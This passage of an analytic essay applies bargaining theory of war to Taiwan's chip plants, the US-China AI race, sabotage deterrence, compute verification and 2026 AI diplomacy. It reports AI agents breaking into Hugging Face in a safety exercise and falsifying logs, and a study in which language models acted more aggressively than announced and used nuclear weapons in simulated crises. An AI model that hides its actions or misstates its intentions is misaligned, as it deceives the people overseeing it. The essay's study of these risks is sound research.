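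Less is publicly known about disabling the machines on purpose. Bloomberg News reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML and TSMC could shut down the most advanced machines remotely. The companies have not explained publicly how this would work, and a shutdown might fail if China cut the island's communications first. Even if it did, the machines would soon need spare parts.

### A plan to make the island worthless

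In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that the destruction be deliberate. They thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened, so they wanted to deter an invasion by making victory worthless. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg stays whole beneath a broken nest.

Under McKinney and Harris's plan, Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants as soon as it confirmed an invasion, perhaps with an automatic trigger. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers and to stop chip exports to China, which made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020. Taiwan could also aim missiles at chip plants on the mainland and prepare for guerrilla war. In return, the United States would assure China that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence, to make waiting easier for Beijing. McKinney and Harris cite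 as a precedent Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck the iron mines that supplied Germany.

In the example, the plan would destroy the whole chip industry instead of 70 percent of it, raising the share of the prize that China loses after winning from 0.43 to 0.58.

This effect depends on how much China values the chips. An analyst quoted by Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes a war over Taiwan as "a fight over the core conception of modern China's soul". If chips make up only a tenth of what China values in Taiwan, the same wartime damage gives a w of 0.16. Destroying the entire industry then raises China's loss after victory from 0.19 to 0.22.

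McKinney and Harris reply that Chinese leaders also care about economic growth and stability at home, which an invasion would endanger. They quote Mao Zedong, who told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that he would not want Taiwan back yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. Mao's remark suggests that a Chinese leader can put off unification when the drawbacks are too great. But the drawback he had in mind was the trouble of governing hostile people, which automated control would reduce.

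Taiwanese officials have rejected the idea of destroying the plants. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that it was unnecessary because TSMC could not keep producing without foreign equipment. In 2023, defence minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's own missiles need advanced chips, so destroying the plants would weaken its defence during a war. It recommends an embargo on chip sales to China instead.

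### Would Taiwan destroy its own wealth?

McKinney and Harris accept that the threat to destroy the plants will work only if China believes it. But once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would ruin people who may have to go on living on the island. Suppose they could expect to keep a fifth of the industry's income under Chinese rule. Destroying the plants would cost them that fifth and bring them only revenge. If China expects them to hold back for this reason, the threat will not deter it.

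An automatic trigger would remove their choice, but it could go off by mistake. At a discount factor of 0.95, the industry is worth 20 years' income. A 1 percent chance each year of destroying it in a false alarm would therefore cost a fifth of its yearly income on average.

It is easier to believe that engineers and foreign suppliers would leave than that Taiwan would blow up its own plants. Many engineers would want to escape anyway, and a supplier that stopped servicing the machines would lose a customer but keep its own factories. Without the engineers and suppliers, the plants could stop working even if Taiwan left them intact.

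### The risk of nuclear war

War games have given little support to the claim that China could probably win despite American intervention. *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes 24 runs of a simulated invasion, and in most of them Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated China. But the American side lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships, and the war left Taiwan's economy in ruins. While the games were still under way, Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the United States usually lost about 500 aircraft, 20 surface ships and two aircraft carriers.

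The researchers later added nuclear weapons to the game and ran it 15 times. *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* reports that the pressure to use these weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat might threaten Communist Party rule. Three runs ended in a nuclear holocaust. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the game was used to explore what might push commanders to use nuclear weapons and didn't measure how likely they were to do so, so these results don't give an estimate of the real risk.

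Even a small risk of nuclear war can greatly widen the bargaining range. Suppose a conventional war would waste 0.13 of the prize, but each side also sees a 1 percent chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 20 times the prize's value. That risk makes war worth 0.20 less to each side, which widens the range from 0.13 to 0.53. By the same method as before, a power shift would have to exceed about 0.61 to make war certain.

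This protection is less secure for Taiwan because the weapons belong to the United States. If China expects the United States to stay out for fear of nuclear war, it no longer has to subtract the 0.20, and its chance of winning also rises. Nuclear weapons can therefore make an invasion more attractive if they deter the defender's ally more than they deter the attacker.

### Punishment by other countries

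The United Nations Charter has banned the use of force against another state's territory since 1945. No court can enforce this ban against a great power, but it gives other governments a shared reason to punish a conqueror by imposing sanctions, arming its enemies or forming alliances against it. These penalties add to what an attacker stands to lose, even when the territory is easy to hold.

Suppose outsiders would impose a penalty worth 0.10 of the oil region's value on whichever state attacked. After both states automate control, the penalty lowers the value of attacking by 0.10 for each of them, which widens the bargaining range from 0.13 to 0.33. A's minimum demand falls from 0.522 to 0.422. This is less than the 0.45 that A gets under the old treaty, so A would no longer attack to escape it. But the penalty has to last, because these figures assume a loss of 0.10 every year forever,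 which is equivalent to 0.44 a year for five years. A single year of sanctions would do much less.

The study by Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *If China Attacks Taiwan*, gives some reason to doubt that other countries would punish China for long after a failed invasion. Sanctions on Chinese companies and freezes on leaders' assets are highly likely, according to the study, but wider trade restrictions would probably ease once the fighting stopped. The UN General Assembly is unlikely to condemn China because China has many partners, and more than 50 of them backed it in votes on Hong Kong. After Russia invaded Ukraine, more than 140 UN members condemned Russia, and Finland and Sweden joined NATO, but Russia continued the war.

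Greitens and colleagues conclude that international penalties alone are unlikely to deter China. They expect economic losses to matter more in a limited conflict, because China relies on foreign markets for growth and could still back down. If Beijing chose a major war, it would probably have accepted economic disaster already. Brookings (2022) makes a more optimistic case for threatening punishment together with partners. If the threat failed, the United States could still choose whether to fight.

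The norm against conquest is also harder to apply to Taiwan, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China calls the dispute an internal matter. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, says China could call a blockade a "quarantine" and present it as law enforcement on its own territory. Unlike a blockade, a quarantine is not an act of war under international law, so that label could give other countries an excuse to do nothing.

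### Taking the island without wrecking it

A blockade might also let China capture more of the industry intact. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would reduce Taiwan's output by 12.5 percent in the first year, compared with 40 percent in a war. Idle plants might need months to resume exports, but they could recover. If Taiwan surrendered, w could be small, and the cost of occupation would matter much more to China.

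CSIS tested this possibility in 26 runs of a game set in 2028. China's actions ranged from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to attacks on American bases in Japan. The organisers fixed the level of violence in most runs and let the players choose it in five. In each turn, which represented a week, the organisers calculated how many ships were available, how many reached Taiwan and how much electricity their cargo could produce. The players then made new decisions.

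In a war game of a Chinese blockade, Taiwan's electricity fell to 20 percent of normal by the ninth week, when the coal ran out, if no imports got through. In one 20-week run, American and Taiwanese convoys were attacked offshore, and electricity fell to 35 percent before the convoys restored it. Taiwan and the United States lost more than a hundred merchant ships, and each side lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships. A blockade could therefore take the island without heavy losses only if the United States stayed out or Taiwan gave in quickly. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) quotes the study's caveat that China could completely cut off imports if it was willing to fight a wider war and Taiwan kept its response limited.

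Changes in the chip industry could also lower w. If companies moved four fifths of Taiwan's chip production abroad, chips would make up less of the island's remaining value, and the same fighting would destroy 0.20 of that value. Or suppose the plants stayed but needed so few people that a victor could restart them. If a war then permanently destroyed only 20 percent of the chip industry, w would fall to 0.15.

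| Chip industry | Fighting loss, w | Power shift that makes war certain, o = 0.30 | Power shift that makes war certain, o = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Taiwan, hard to restart | 0.40 | None is large enough | 0.75 |
| Mostly abroad | 0.20 | None is large enough | 0.30 |
| In Taiwan, easy to restart | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

A low occupation loss is much more dangerous when the prize can survive the fighting. If the plants are easy to restart, cutting the occupation loss to 0.03 reduces the power shift needed for war from 0.82 to 0.22.

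Moving production abroad has a partly offsetting effect. It shrinks the prize to 0.6 of its former value, so sanctions that would have cost China 0.10 of the old prize would cost it 0.17 of the smaller one. But other countries would also lose less from a war over Taiwan and might be less willing to defend it. Some of this shift in production is already under way. Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who contributed to the Bloomberg Economics report, expect the number of German cars that depend on Taiwanese chips to fall from up to 1.9 million in 2026 to about 1 million in 2030, as advanced production grows in the United States and Europe.

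If China won and could get the plants running again, it would gain the whole prize. Replacing the engineers with machines would not be enough to restart the plants, though, because the machines would still need foreign parts and servicing. China would have to provide these itself or find a supplier willing to break an embargo.

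## The race for advanced AI: preventive attack and enforceable limits

The advanced AI that governments compete over could make occupation cheap. It could also give one side a sudden military advantage, and a rival that expected this might attack first. But AI may make some promises easier to check or enforce, so a deal that would otherwise fail could hold.

### Could a lead in AI be decisive?

President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted the remark, crediting CBS News, in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

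*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the argument for such claims. If AI systems could do AI research by themselves, many thousands of copies could work day and night on their own successors. A country a few months ahead might then pull far ahead before its rivals could respond. It might, for example, build defences good enough to stop a nuclear counterattack. The argument requires that a small lead in AI become a large one and that the large lead produce military power before others catch up.

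Both steps are open to doubt. Ideas and models spread quickly, so a lead may be hard to keep. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that institutions take much longer to adopt an invention than laboratories take to produce it. An army would still have to test new weapons, manufacture them and learn to use them. Even a brilliant design for a missile interceptor would not protect a country until factories had built thousands of interceptors.

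Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will soon let a country disarm a major nuclear power. The attacker would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, because a few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Its rival could also respond with decoys or more warheads.

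These doubts seem stronger about the speed of the shift than about its eventual size. But even if the sceptics are right, a rival government may still attack if it believes that whoever wins the race wins everything.

### A shift of 0.3

Suppose AI would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.6 within a year, or only to 0.35 if the sceptics are right. The total war loss, d, is 0.40 if occupation is still expensive and 0.13 if machines have made it cheap. Combining the two shifts in power with the two values of d gives four cases, to which we can apply the preventive-war condition from the discussion of 1914, assuming very patient states.

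| Power shift, D | Total war loss, d | Value to B of attacking now | Most B can keep by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.79 | Peace possible |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.609 | 0.696 | Peace possible |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.64 | Peace possible |
| 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.609 | 0.478 | War certain |

With these numbers, neither the power shift nor low occupation costs would make war certain alone, but together they do. The power shift is more basic, because a shift above 0.67 would make war certain even with high occupation costs, while low occupation costs give B no preventive motive if A isn't growing stronger.

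In this example, the risk of nuclear war protects the peace only as long as A fears it too. In the Taiwan case, a risk that lowered the value of war by 0.20 for each side raised the shift needed for war to 0.61. If A's lead in AI will also let it block B's missiles next year, A will no longer subtract that 0.20 and can demand more. Attacking now is worth 0.409 to B, and because B foresees A's higher demands, a shift of about 0.38 is enough to make waiting worse. Even before it works, a technology that could neutralise nuclear weapons therefore raises the risk of war.

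### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

B may have an option less costly than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying and covertly interfering with a rival's training runs (the long computations that produce a model). If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles.

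*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that something like this deterrence already exists, because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states tell each other in advance how they would respond and build large data centres away from cities.

In the last row of the table, sabotage could be much better for B than war. Suppose sabotage costs B 0.02 a year and, if it works, keeps A's chance of winning at 0.3. B can then keep up to 0.739, before subtracting the cost of the sabotage. If B has only one chance to act, sabotage is better for B than war when it is at least 58 percent likely to work.

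Sabotage can also create a risk of war when B would not have started one. In the third row, with d at 0.40, B prefers waiting to war. But successful sabotage would let it keep up to 0.82, minus the same 0.02, instead of 0.64. If the sabotage is sure to work unless A responds with war, B gains from trying it as long as the chance of war is below 40 percent.

Critics have questioned whether governments could tell when to act. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that spies who watch chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms or mistake ordinary work for one. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, focuses more on the threshold for acting. A threat deters only if the rival knows what would trigger it, and the trigger has to come early enough for sabotage to work, which may mean before AI systems are rapidly improving themselves.

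The third objection is that sabotage may lead to war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after it has been attacked, but a state that bombs a data centre starts the violence, perhaps against a rival with nuclear weapons, and may only delay the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that spies don't need perfect information because secrets can leak through a large project's many employees and devices. They would treat an attempt to fully automate AI research as the main trigger, and they point out that nuclear deterrence has also worked without perfectly clear lines. They think states that fear for their survival will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves of it, so governments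 should prepare limited responses beforehand.

The reply on spying is only partly convincing, because *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that companies protect their models from theft by terrorists, and better security would keep out foreign spies too. The reply on escalation gives better reasons to talk to rivals than to expect sabotage to stay limited.

Accidents make the problem harder. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If agents broke into a Chinese laboratory in a similar way at a tense moment, China might reasonably take it for American sabotage.

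### Attacking on suspicion

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses uncertainty about a rival's progress. Power usually shifts quickly because a state chooses to invest in new weapons. If its rival can see the investment and would attack in response, the state has no reason to invest, and peace holds. If the investment might stay hidden, the state may go ahead, hoping to finish the weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without proof that the state is investing.

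A simplified version uses the same numbers as before. A can start a secret AI programme that costs 0.05 a year and would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6. B attacks if it finds the programme. If it finds nothing, B attacks only when the shift, multiplied by the chance that a programme exists, exceeds d/(1 − d). B needs to be about 50 percent sure that a programme exists if d is 0.13, but only 18 percent sure if d is 0.05. If d is 0.40, B won't attack even if it is certain.

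If d is 0.13 and B can hold A to the least that A would accept, a successful programme is worth 0.261 to A. The threat of attack then reliably deters A only if B would find at least 81 percent of secret programmes. If B would find only half, A builds some of the time in equilibrium, and B sometimes attacks after finding nothing. This is because A would always build if B never attacked without proof, but B would always attack if A always built.

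| Total war loss, d | Chance that A builds | Chance that B attacks after finding nothing | Chance that B attacks an A with no programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 66% | 62% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 65% | 46% |

When the costs of war fall, A builds less often, but B is more likely to attack A by mistake. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more often states will use it against rivals that are not arming. The exact figures depend on A losing little when B attacks, which makes A unusually reckless.

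This kind of mistake is easy to imagine with AI. Iraq could at least open its weapons sites to inspectors, but a company that says it is not automating its research would have to prove that thousands of chips are not being used for that purpose.

### Trade barriers as an alternative to attack

Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, show how a rising state can discourage an attack by reducing the value of winning. In their model, two states divide the value of a shared market, and the rising state decides whether to keep a trade barrier that reduces this value. The declining state can accept its share or start a trade war or a military one. The winner takes the whole market permanently, but if war breaks out while the barrier is in place, the barrier also becomes permanent.

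Suppose the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.4. Without a barrier, the market is worth 1 a year. A war costs each side two years' income, equivalent to 0.10 a year at a discount factor of 0.95. War now is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.60 a year to the declining state. If it waits a year, the rising state can hold it to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.30. Even if the declining state gets the whole market in the first year, waiting is worth only about 0.34, so it attacks.

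Suppose the rising state keeps a barrier that cuts the market's value to 0.55. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.285 to the declining state. If the declining state waits, the rising state will remove the barrier after the power shift, and the declining state will get 0.30 a year from the restored market. Waiting is now better than war. The rising state loses part of one year's trade but then gets about 0.69 a year, instead of the 0.20 it would expect from a war.

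The barrier works without slowing the rising state's growth, because war would make the loss permanent and peace would end it. The result is much weaker if the victor could remove the barrier, though Liu and Wen say it still holds as long as war makes free trade sufficiently less likely.

They apply the model to the United States and China. They argue that high barriers helped keep the peace before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and that removing them made the 2018 trade war more likely by raising the value of economic dominance. But they also say that after 2001 China's power grew faster and conflict became less costly for the United States. Either change could have led to the trade war, which started 17 years after the barriers came down.

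### Chip controls work differently

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States.

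In Liu and Wen's model, the rising state keeps the barrier, but with chip controls, the state that fears being overtaken imposes it to slow its rival. This is closer to what Schram calls "hassling", or low-level conflict that reduces a coming power shift. If controls cut the shift from 0.30 to 0.15 when d is 0.13, waiting becomes almost exactly as good as war for the declining state.

But it isn't clear which country is declining. If the United States gets a decisive AI system first, China is the declining country, and chip controls make its expected decline steeper. Chip controls can therefore give the United States less reason to attack and China more.

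The controls may also fail to slow China for long. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," Trump said, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under licence, because China is building its own. He thinks China is probably many years behind.

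If the United States credibly promised to lift its chip controls later, they would be more like Liu and Wen's barrier, because China could expect better trade in the future. Trump has suggested selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. That sale would give China little to wait for, since the United States would still keep the newest chips for itself.

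### Limits that both sides can check

A verified limit on computing power could help even if it only slowed AI development. Suppose an agreement spreads the rise in the last row of the first table evenly over six years. As in the earlier example of a slow rise, A can compensate B in advance by letting B have all the income during those years. This is worth 0.616 a year to B, slightly more than the 0.609 it would get from war.

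Computing power is a natural target for limits because training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make. Inspectors could count the chips and then check what they are used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a method in which each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training. The owner later gives a record of the training run to inspectors, who repeat small parts of it to see whether the results match the snapshots. A secret run would leave snapshots that match no declared run.

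*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) identifies six ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of them at once. But much of the hardware doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested against attack, and a monitoring system could leak commercial or military secrets.

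In the example of the secret programme, inspections would have to catch 81 percent of violations. Five independent methods that each caught 30 percent would together catch 83 percent. As algorithms improved, a state could do more with the same chips, so the two sides would have to keep lowering any limit. They would also need a penalty that each believed the other would impose. When war is very costly, B won't attack even after it catches A cheating, so the penalty would have to be something else, such as sanctions or sabotage.

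### Sharing control of the system

The two states could merge their projects instead of limiting each other's. In the original preventive-war example, B could not trust A's promise to take only 0.35 a year. If neither state could run the AI system without the other, A's chance of winning would stay at 0.3, and A would have no reason to demand more.

Such a deal could survive some risk of betrayal. Suppose A might soon seize the system and gain the advantage after all. B keeps 0.65 if the deal holds and at most 0.478 if A seizes the system. The deal is better for B than a war worth 0.609 as long as the chance of a seizure is below about 24 percent. Splitting the essential chips and passwords between the two countries would lower the risk, although either could then shut the system down.

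The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned the dangerous facilities, and the United States would have given up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union refused to accept controls while the Americans still had their bombs. A merger of AI projects would face the same difficulty if one side were already ahead, because one side would have to give up an advantage first.

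AI companies could merge more easily than countries can, because courts enforce contracts between companies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building advanced AI first, and to assist it. But OpenAI would largely decide for itself whether a rival qualified.

### Machines that can prove what they will do

Unlike a person's intentions, a computer program's code can be shown to others. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, used this to show how players could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Each player submits a program that can read the other's. One program cooperates if the other is identical to it and otherwise betrays. If both players submit this program, neither gains by switching, because the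 other's program would then betray. Each player thus commits to cooperate only if the other has made the same commitment.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. A state may be unwilling to prove how strong it is because doing so would show its rival how to defeat it. In the paper's model, an agent can reveal its secrets only to an agent whose code guarantees that it won't exploit them. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that under certain conditions such agents can avoid the losses that private information usually causes.

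Their method would help in the oil region when B has automated control and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A's machines work. Earlier, B stood firm in this situation, which was worth 0.489 to it but risked war. Suppose A can prove to B's agent that its machines work, and the agent has committed itself to conceding 0.522 in that case and to forgetting the technical details. If A offers no proof, B keeps to the old treaty. B now expects

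0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.478 = 0.528

There is no war, and B can give A part of its gain of 0.039 for taking part.

All of this assumes that the program controls what the state does. A general can ignore it, and a government can show one program to its rival while running another. The hardware checks for computing limits might confirm which program is running, but they can't stop a president from shutting it off. Reading the code of a modern AI system doesn't reveal how it will behave, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

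An agent also can't disclose what nobody knows, such as how well an untried surveillance system would control a foreign population. And the power to commit can itself cause conflict. In what researchers call a commitment race, each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. If both commit to demanding 0.7 of the prize, the demands add up to 1.4, and neither can back down.

### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

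Today's language models can announce what they intend to do, but rivals can judge them only by their past behaviour. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three of them in this situation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

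On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected model was informed that this was an accident.

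At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a higher level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. This matters for bargaining theory because in most of the examples so far, the threatened side avoids war by conceding something.

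The models' announcements could mislead an opponent. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels it acted more aggressively than announced in 70 percent of cases. Its reliability at low levels was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a serious crisis.

Deadlines also changed the results. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models but 75 percent of those with a deadline, and its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900 out of 1,000. Escalating more under a deadline resembles the logic of preventive war. However, Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

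Similar caution applies to the games about rising and declining powers. The models gave preventive reasons for acting in all of them, but the prompt encouraged this. In one explanation, Claude cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The sample is also small, and the models risked nothing by fighting. The study is better evidence that a language model can escalate when its users expect restraint than of how often it would do so in a real crisis.

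### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI but have not agreed on any limits that either could check. They held a first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). During the visit they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence".

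Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the two presidents had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control. The Czech Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

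Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding. Monitoring would be hard because an officer who takes no more than two seconds to approve each target a machine suggests, and approves them all, is technically making the decision. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. He had told the summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

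The dispute over chips continues alongside the talks. China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The incident channel could still help with one danger of sabotage deterrence, because a government could use it to say that a cyberattack by its AI agents was an accident. Its rival would have little reason to believe this without evidence, since a saboteur would say the same. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks how long the channel lasts will depend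 on how well it protects sensitive information.
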